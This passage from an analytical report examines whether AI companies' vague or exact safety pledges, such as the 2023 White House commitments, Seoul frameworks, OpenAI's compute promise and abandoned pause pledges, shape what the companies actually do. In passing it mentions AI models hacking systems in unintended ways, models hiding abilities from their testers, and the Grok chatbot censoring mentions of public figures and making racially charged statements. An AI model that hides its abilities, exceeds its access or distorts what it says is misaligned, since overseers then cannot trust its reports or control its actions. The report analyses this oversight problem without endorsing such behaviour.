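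Shared minimum standards would largely solve the problem of auditors measuring each company against whatever it chose. The signatories have promised minimum standards by the end of January 2027, but the problem will remain if each company writes its own.

### Fewer false reports

One clear advantage of vague pledges is that they give companies little reason to alter figures. Students in the word game lied most often when they had just missed their goal, and a company with no threshold can't narrowly miss one. We should instead expect the company to exaggerate when it describes its safety work.

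This prediction is the hardest to check because nobody can expose a false claim unless it is specific. Investigators would need a second set of records that the company doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's logs of the computing used for safety tests. If they found invented figures as often under vague pledges as under exact ones, the prediction would be wrong.

The Joint Commitment's promise about hacking is an exception, because companies have to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which implies a target of zero. A company will usually be the first to know about an incident, and it can influence whether anyone else hears of it. The students in the word game were in much the same position, because they had a hard target and marked their own work.

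A company might conceal incidents, but it is more likely to argue about what counts as one. It could say that it meant a model to explore a network and that the model only went further than expected. English ambulance services had similar freedom in deciding which calls were life-threatening. An outside auditor who can read the incident logs would make both problems less likely.

### Routine duties and unsolved research

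Vague wording is likely to do the most harm where companies already know how to do the work, because specific performance goals help most on simple tasks and can hinder people who are still looking for a method. AI safety includes both kinds of work. Companies already know how to publish test results, report a break-in and control who can copy a file. For these duties, leaving out a date or level mostly gives them an excuse to delay.

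Other problems have no known solution. For example, nobody has a reliable way to find out whether an AI system that is more capable than its testers is hiding some of its abilities. A target such as "cut hidden abilities to 1% by June" could do harm, because researchers under pressure might abandon a promising method after a few bad results, as in the stock-prediction experiment, or choose a test that the system is likely to pass. A learning goal would avoid both risks.

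The table gives invented examples for both kinds of work.

| Work | Vague promise | Exact goal | Type of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | "Be transparent about our models" | Publish the results for every new model on the day of its release | Performance |
| Reporting break-ins | "Report incidents responsibly" | Notify the government within 72 hours of discovery | Performance |
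| Protecting model weights | "Invest in security" | Withstand two attempted break-ins by hired experts each year | Performance |
| Detecting hidden abilities | "Prioritize research" | Try five detection methods by June and publish every result, including failures | Learning |

The learning goal still has a number and a date, so outsiders can check whether the company reached it. The company could cheat by trying five weak methods, but publishing the results would let other researchers judge their quality. The evidence for learning goals comes mostly from small studies, so it is weaker than the evidence for exact performance goals on simple work.

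This prediction would be weaker if companies performed routine duties equally well with and without dates, or if a numerical performance target sped up progress on a problem nobody had known how to approach. Some work will also change from one kind to the other. Once researchers find a dependable test for hidden abilities, running it before every release becomes a routine duty, and a performance goal will suit it.

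### Companies that choose vague words on purpose

In most of the experiments, participants accepted the goal that a researcher gave them. AI companies help write their own pledges, and may prefer vague wording because it leaves them free to change their plans.

Lawyers sometimes recommend avoiding specific targets. Mondaq's *2026 Annual Report And Proxy Season*, a guide for American public companies, suggests that companies limit their liability by describing climate initiatives "in aspirational terms" rather than as commitments to specific results. It makes an exception for companies that are already working toward a goal by a set date and are ready to report on it. The same reasoning applies to other public promises, including those about AI.

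If companies follow such advice, a vague pledge is more a sign that the company does not intend to do much than a cause of weak effort, much as Dahlmann and his colleagues argued about weak climate targets. Rewriting the pledge would then change little.

The threat of punishment could make pledges even vaguer. Londono argues that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, could punish signatories for breaking their promises. But officials would have to show that a company had broken one, which is far easier with "hire an auditor by December 31" than with a word like "robust". A company that fears the commission has a reason to avoid exact promises, unless the government requires them.

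Vague wording can also come from honest compromise. King Charles said that the talks on the Dumfries House Principles had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Competitors who disagree about how much caution is enough can all sign a statement that prudence is common sense. Some of them will then do far more than others. Goal-setting research also predicts uneven effort from vague goals, but for a different reason.

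A company's conduct alone will rarely show which explanation is right. The company will probably praise itself and put releases first whether its managers lack a clear standard or never meant to do much. The explanations differ more in what they predict if an outsider sets an exact target. If managers lacked a clear standard, the company's effort should rise even without a penalty, but a company that chose the wording to protect its freedom will resist the target, negotiate it down or meet it only on paper.

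The deadlines of December 3 are a weak test of this because the companies agreed to them. A signatory that wanted to comply only on paper could hire an auditor on December 30 and give them little to examine.

Still, the strategic explanation is incomplete, because people in a company have different aims. Even if lawyers chose the wording to limit liability, safety researchers may fully intend to keep the promise. For them, the pledge works much like a "do your best" goal. When a release date approaches and a manager asks why testing needs another ten days, the researchers can't point to a sentence in the pledge that requires the extra time.

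### The case for flexibility

Vague wording may also be right when nobody yet knows which risks matter most. The King told guests at the launch that the principles could never be "the final word on a subject that is evolving so rapidly" (LBC, *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values (Khaleej Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). Ditchley offers the text as a set of values and limits that companies and governments can use to judge their choices when new dilemmas arise (Constantin, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

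In the week of the launch, AI companies warned that advances in their technology could undermine the encryption that protects online banking and government secrets. The White House said that the companies' recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". However large the danger was, a 2023 promise to run a fixed number of bias tests would have given a company no reason to look for it. Similarly, the proofreading students who were told to do their best caught more of the errors that nobody had mentioned.

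But those students had one paragraph to correct and nothing else to do. An AI company has products to sell, and it can use the freedom in a vague pledge either to look for new dangers or to spend less on looking for them. The argument for flexibility depends on companies choosing to look without being required to.

A company can also set specific targets without fixing its list of risks in advance. For example, it could let an outside group choose four risks for it to investigate each quarter and promise to publish its findings within thirty days. The group could add encryption as soon as someone raised a concern about it, and the company would still have a number and a deadline that it could miss.

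The toy-making game also suggests that unstable situations call for shorter deadlines, since students with near-term goals coped best with its changing prices. A safety target for 2030 might well be obsolete by 2028, while a target for the next three months has less time to become outdated, and the companies can replace it when it expires.

The signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised to meet regularly to set new standards and best practices, so they have a chance to show that Zuckerberg was right to call the accord a start. They first agreed on controls with no dates or levels, and two months later they had dates but still no levels. If later meetings set levels that a company could fail to reach, the vague wording will have been a reasonable first step on a subject the signatories did not yet understand well enough to measure.

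## Does the record of AI companies' pledges fit the predictions?

Parts of the record fit the predictions, but the evidence rarely shows that a pledge's wording caused the result. Most companies kept an exact promise to publish a document before a summit, a task that took little effort and was due soon. Leading companies have missed or rewritten promises that would have required them to give up computing power or time. Companies have usually published too little about their vague promises for outsiders to tell how hard they tried to keep them.

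### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the 2023 commitments: seven in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. They split the promise to prioritize research on societal risks into four questions, including whether the company advances safety research and whether it protects children.

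The researchers then searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 (76%). This is only moderate agreement, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, and a manager reading the same sentences would have had just as much room to decide what they required.

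Companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average is slightly higher in the published version by Wang and colleagues, at 53% or 54%.

The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight 43%. The commitments may have changed the early signatories more, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited those companies' businesses better, which is the same self-selection problem as in the pollution programs. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so we can't tell how much any of them changed.

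### Did the more definite commitments do better?

If definite wording helps, companies should score higher and vary less on commitments that name a definite action, which the table tests. The second column is a judgment, because none of the eight commitments states a level or a deadline. The spread is the standard deviation of the sixteen companies' scores, calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures.

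| Commitment | Does it name a definite action? | Average score | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | Yes | 92% | 25 |
| Reporting what models can and can't do | Yes | 64% | 22 |
| Research on societal risks | No | 55% | 22 |
| Sharing information about risks | Partly | 50% | 28 |
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave | Partly | 35% | 34 |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | No | 35% | 28 |
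| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | Yes | 34% | 38 |
| Securing model weights | Yes | 17% | 26 |

Companies' scores don't track how specifically each commitment is worded. Companies did worst on securing model weights, although that commitment names particular protections, such as a program to detect threats from insiders. They did better than average on the societal risks commitment, which the researchers call the clearest example of vague wording. Their scores also varied less on that commitment than on almost any other, whereas goal-setting research predicts that vague goals make performance vary more.

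The scoring method could have produced much of this pattern. A zero may mean only that a company published nothing, and companies have good reason to keep their model security secret. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on weight security, so the 17% is a better measure of disclosure than of security. But the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the zeros, because at least one company satisfied each of the three questions without obviously helping thieves.

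(The published version gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible. With eleven companies at zero and none at full marks, the average can't exceed 21%.)

The researchers also marked vague promises generously, giving a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company acted against the promise elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. The invented companies in the previous section, Northfield with 80 researchers and Southmere with four, would probably both have earned the point for advancing safety research. A yes-or-no score with a low bar can't show the differences in effort that a vague goal should produce.

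The promise about marking sound and images has the highest average partly because many signatories make no models that generate either, and the researchers gave them the points anyway. Companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still the best result in the table.

A deeper problem is that all eight commitments are do-your-best goals. A promise to reward people who find flaws is more definite than a promise to advance privacy, but a company could meet the first with a single $50 prize. The table therefore compares clear instructions with unclear ones, and can't show what effect a specific, difficult goal would have had.

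All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. None met the criterion for helping citizens understand the technology. This pattern fits the prediction that companies put their effort where it also serves a commercial goal. Another possible reason is that a model's capabilities are much easier to document than a team's authority.

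Wang and colleagues also compared some companies' claims with the scores the researchers had given them, similar to the test of generous self-assessment proposed in the previous section. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information because it publishes documents about its models, but the researchers had counted only sharing that went beyond public documents. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't say whether the program covered its AI systems. Both companies interpreted their pledges in a way that let them pass. These are only examples, and the researchers didn't count how often companies overrated themselves.

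### The 2024 elections accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich about deceptive AI content in elections. They promised, among other things, to develop tools to identify such content, to respond to it, and to be open with the public about their efforts. The accord set no measures of progress and gave no outside group the right to check compliance.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examines what the companies reported over the following year. The center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, looked at three occasions on which signatories could describe their progress:

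- In May 2024, Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask what they had done. About 85% gave him some information.
- In September 2024, the accord's website offered to publish updates. Fewer than half of the signatories sent one.
- In December 2024, the center itself wrote to all 27, and twelve replied.

Across the three occasions, the companies that answered addressed about two-thirds of the accord's eight commitments on average. Some answers included amounts, such as Google's €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. Others included almost nothing to check. The social media company X, for example, wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe what the teams did.

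Such answers fit the prediction that a company with a vague pledge will accept almost any effort as enough. Silence fits it less well, because a company that believed it had kept its promise could easily have said so. Many of the silent companies may have done little, or may have stopped caring whether people thought they had kept their promises.

The signatories were most forthcoming with a powerful senator, which suggests that who asked mattered more than the pledge's wording, as with the ambulance targets. But the senator also asked first, six months before the American election, while the center asked a month after it, and companies may have lost interest by then.

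We also can't judge the accord by its results. The Brennan Center notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. Companies' efforts might explain that, but so might the weakness of the early fakes or voters' habit of ignoring them. The center also accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, so its ratings are probably too generous.

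### A document due by a date

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, come much closer to a specific goal. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework explains how a company will identify and manage severe risks from its models.

In March 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, listed twelve companies with such frameworks. Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories were on the list. The six missing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. A looser count would include Inflection, which had published a short policy on frontier safety in 2023.

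The deadline doesn't explain all ten frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google followed a few days before the Seoul summit. Of the other thirteen companies, seven published one. Several of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, did so in the first eleven days of February 2025. Without a deadline, the publications would probably have been spread more evenly over the year, so the date almost certainly affected when these companies published, and may have affected whether some of them published at all.

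The companies could meet the deadline with a thin document, and xAI did so openly. It marked its framework as a draft and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that second deadline, in May 2025, and published the revision in August. Missing the date had no obvious consequences, and fewer people were watching than in February.

Other frameworks were weak too. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. According to SaferAI, few companies gave a number for how much risk they would accept.

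A later assessment shows where the frameworks stood in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 aspects of safety, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Here are its grades for safety frameworks:

| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published by June 2026? | Grade for safety framework |
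|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Z.ai and Mistral, which signed the pledge but never published a framework, have the same grades as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. Signing seems to have made no difference for the two that signed. The three companies that had frameworks before the deadline was set scored higher than the two that wrote theirs to meet it. That fits the idea that people given a deadline will produce whatever meets it, but the first three companies also had longer to improve their documents and probably cared more about the subject to begin with. Nobody can know what framework Meta would have written without a deadline.

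The companies that published on time met only the easier part of the Seoul pledge. Companies had also agreed to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that point. This part had no deadline and no common measure. More than two years later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that companies still rarely express their thresholds as numbers.

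### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI said it would dedicate to this work, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date.

The percentage and the four-year period make this look like a specific, difficult goal, but the wording left open what share of the company's future computing power the team would get. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and used 50, 100, 200 and 400 units over the next four years. Under the literal wording, the team would get 20 units, less than 3% of the 750 the company used. Someone who heard "20% of OpenAI's computing power" would have expected 150.

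The pledge also didn't specify when in the four years the team would get its share. A company that planned to hand over the whole share in 2027 could claim to be on schedule in 2024. OpenAI published no figures on its progress, so outsiders had no feedback.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. A few days later, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

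In the summer of 2024, five American senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly replied that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what the company had said the year before, but the original pledge covered only one team's research on one problem. The new one could include work the company would have to do anyway, such as testing a product before its release or filtering harmful requests.

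Goal-setting research explains this case fairly well. The goal was distant, with no nearer targets and no published feedback. It also conflicted with launches that had set dates and waiting customers. Experiments give little reason to expect a numerical target to help much under those conditions. In one experiment, people with only a distant goal did worse than people told to do their best.

Other explanations are just as plausible. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and a team whose leader has fallen out with the boss may lose resources whatever the company has promised. Chips were also scarce at the time. The account of refused requests comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been unhappy with the company.

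The number was still useful because senators could ask whether OpenAI would honor its 20%, and reporters could ask the staff how much they had received. OpenAI also promised that month to "prioritize" research on societal risks, but that promise contained no figure to ask about.

### Promises to pause

Several companies had said they would stop developing or releasing a model if its dangers exceeded their safeguards. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Google DeepMind has effectively canceled the pauses described in earlier versions of its framework.

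Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that its panel includes several researchers who share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to modify, since their customers can add their own safety controls. The institute also doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed. These are good reasons to treat the letter grades with caution. The evidence that companies weakened their promises is easier to trust, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

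The pause promises named an action and a condition, so they were more specific than a promise to be careful. But most of the thresholds described dangerous abilities without setting measured levels, and the company usually decided whether a model had crossed one. Companies could easily interpret such promises in their own favor. They rewrote them anyway, which suggests that even a loosely defined pause had become a real constraint.

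The simplest explanation is that stopping development for a few months could let a rival take the lead, while a safety framework takes only a few people's time. The companies also make a moral argument, that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone if a careless one carries on. They may be sincere, and even right, but the argument applied equally when they first made the promises. The pressure to abandon those promises grew as the models became more capable and more profitable. Reviewers warned that if each company relaxes its rules whenever others do, they will all end up with weak rules.

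The companies' rules on military use changed in a similar way, with one exception. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their systems. A ban is an exact goal because the permitted amount is zero. Anthropic kept two narrower limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use. This is the clearest case in the record of a company losing business to keep an exact promise.

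Even there, the company lacked feedback. When reporters asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use had stayed within the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. But a company can't really tell whether a customer is following its rules without seeing how the customer uses its product.

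A list of broken or weakened promises is a biased sample, like the hospital scandals. Companies never have to rewrite an open-ended pledge, so the list will contain mostly specific pledges, even if companies take those more seriously.

### Anthropic's roadmap

The new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer includes the company's promise to pause. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, model behavior, safeguards against misuse and public policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its own progress openly.

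One example it gave was to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug-bounty program combined. This is close to what Locke and Latham recommend, because it sets a level the company has not reached and leaves the method open. Another example was to start ambitious security research projects, a goal the company can meet just by starting them. Counting finished goals would give the two equal weight.

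The roadmap replaces one large promise with many smaller ones, and companies have a better record with small promises. Anthropic writes the goals, grades its own work and can revise the list, so it is in the same position as the students in the word game. Good grades would be weak evidence unless an outsider could repeat the grading. The policy provides for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company credit for this. Extending those reviews to the roadmap would make the grades much more informative.

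It is too early to say whether the goals have changed what Anthropic does. The roadmap was less than a year old in December 2026, and a comparison would need to include what the company achieved on the same subjects before it had goals. A fair test would also cover safety work that the roadmap leaves out, which goal-setting research suggests will get less attention.

### What happened after incidents

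If the predictions are right, companies with vague pledges will change course mainly after something goes wrong. One case in the Future of Life Institute's evidence fits this closely. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok censored unflattering mentions of public figures, and in May it made racially charged statements. xAI attributed both incidents to unauthorized changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. The company then published its prompts and promised to update them regularly.

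The institute found that the published prompts had last changed in December 2025, about six months before it stopped collecting evidence. The prompts in use may not have changed since then, or publishing them may have become less of a priority. A promise to publish "regularly" doesn't specify how long a gap is too long. A promise to publish each new prompt within a week would have let anyone with access to the chatbot look for a breach.

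Some evidence counts against the prediction that releases will always come before safety. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies judged some of their recent models too consequential to release without strong restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic restricted the model because of its own test results, although no exact numerical rule required it to. However, keeping a dangerous hacking tool from the public also protects a company from lawsuits and regulators.

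The September 2026 accord can't add anything yet, because its earliest deadline, December 31, has not passed.

### The predictions and the record

The table lists the predictions from the previous section, with one general prediction from the experiments at the top. "Weakly supported" means that the cases point in the predicted direction but other causes could explain them.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Verdict |
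|---|---|---|
| An exact target produces more effort than a vague one | Seven of thirteen companies met the Seoul deadline, but OpenAI reportedly gave its team far less than the promised computing power | Mixed; depends on cost and on who is checking |
| Companies vary more on vague promises than on exact ones | They varied less on the vaguest White House commitment, but the scoring hid differences in effort | Untested |
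| Companies judge their own vague pledges generously | Meta and Salesforce claimed success where researchers disagreed; many answers on elections lacked detail | Weakly supported |
| Work with numbers and dates comes before safety work | OpenAI's safety team reportedly lost out on chips, but companies also restricted some powerful models | Mixed |
| Companies with vague pledges change course mainly after incidents | xAI published its prompts after two incidents | Weakly supported by one case |
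| Vague pledges bring fewer false reports | Nobody has checked companies' claims against independent records | Untested |
| Vague wording does most harm to routine work | Scores for weight security measure disclosure, and no study compares routine work with unsolved research | Untested |
| Companies that chose vague words to stay free will resist exact limits | Four companies weakened promises to pause, though they may have changed their minds for other reasons | Weakly supported |
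| A company can meet an exact goal on paper | xAI published a draft on time, and most frameworks scored poorly | Supported |
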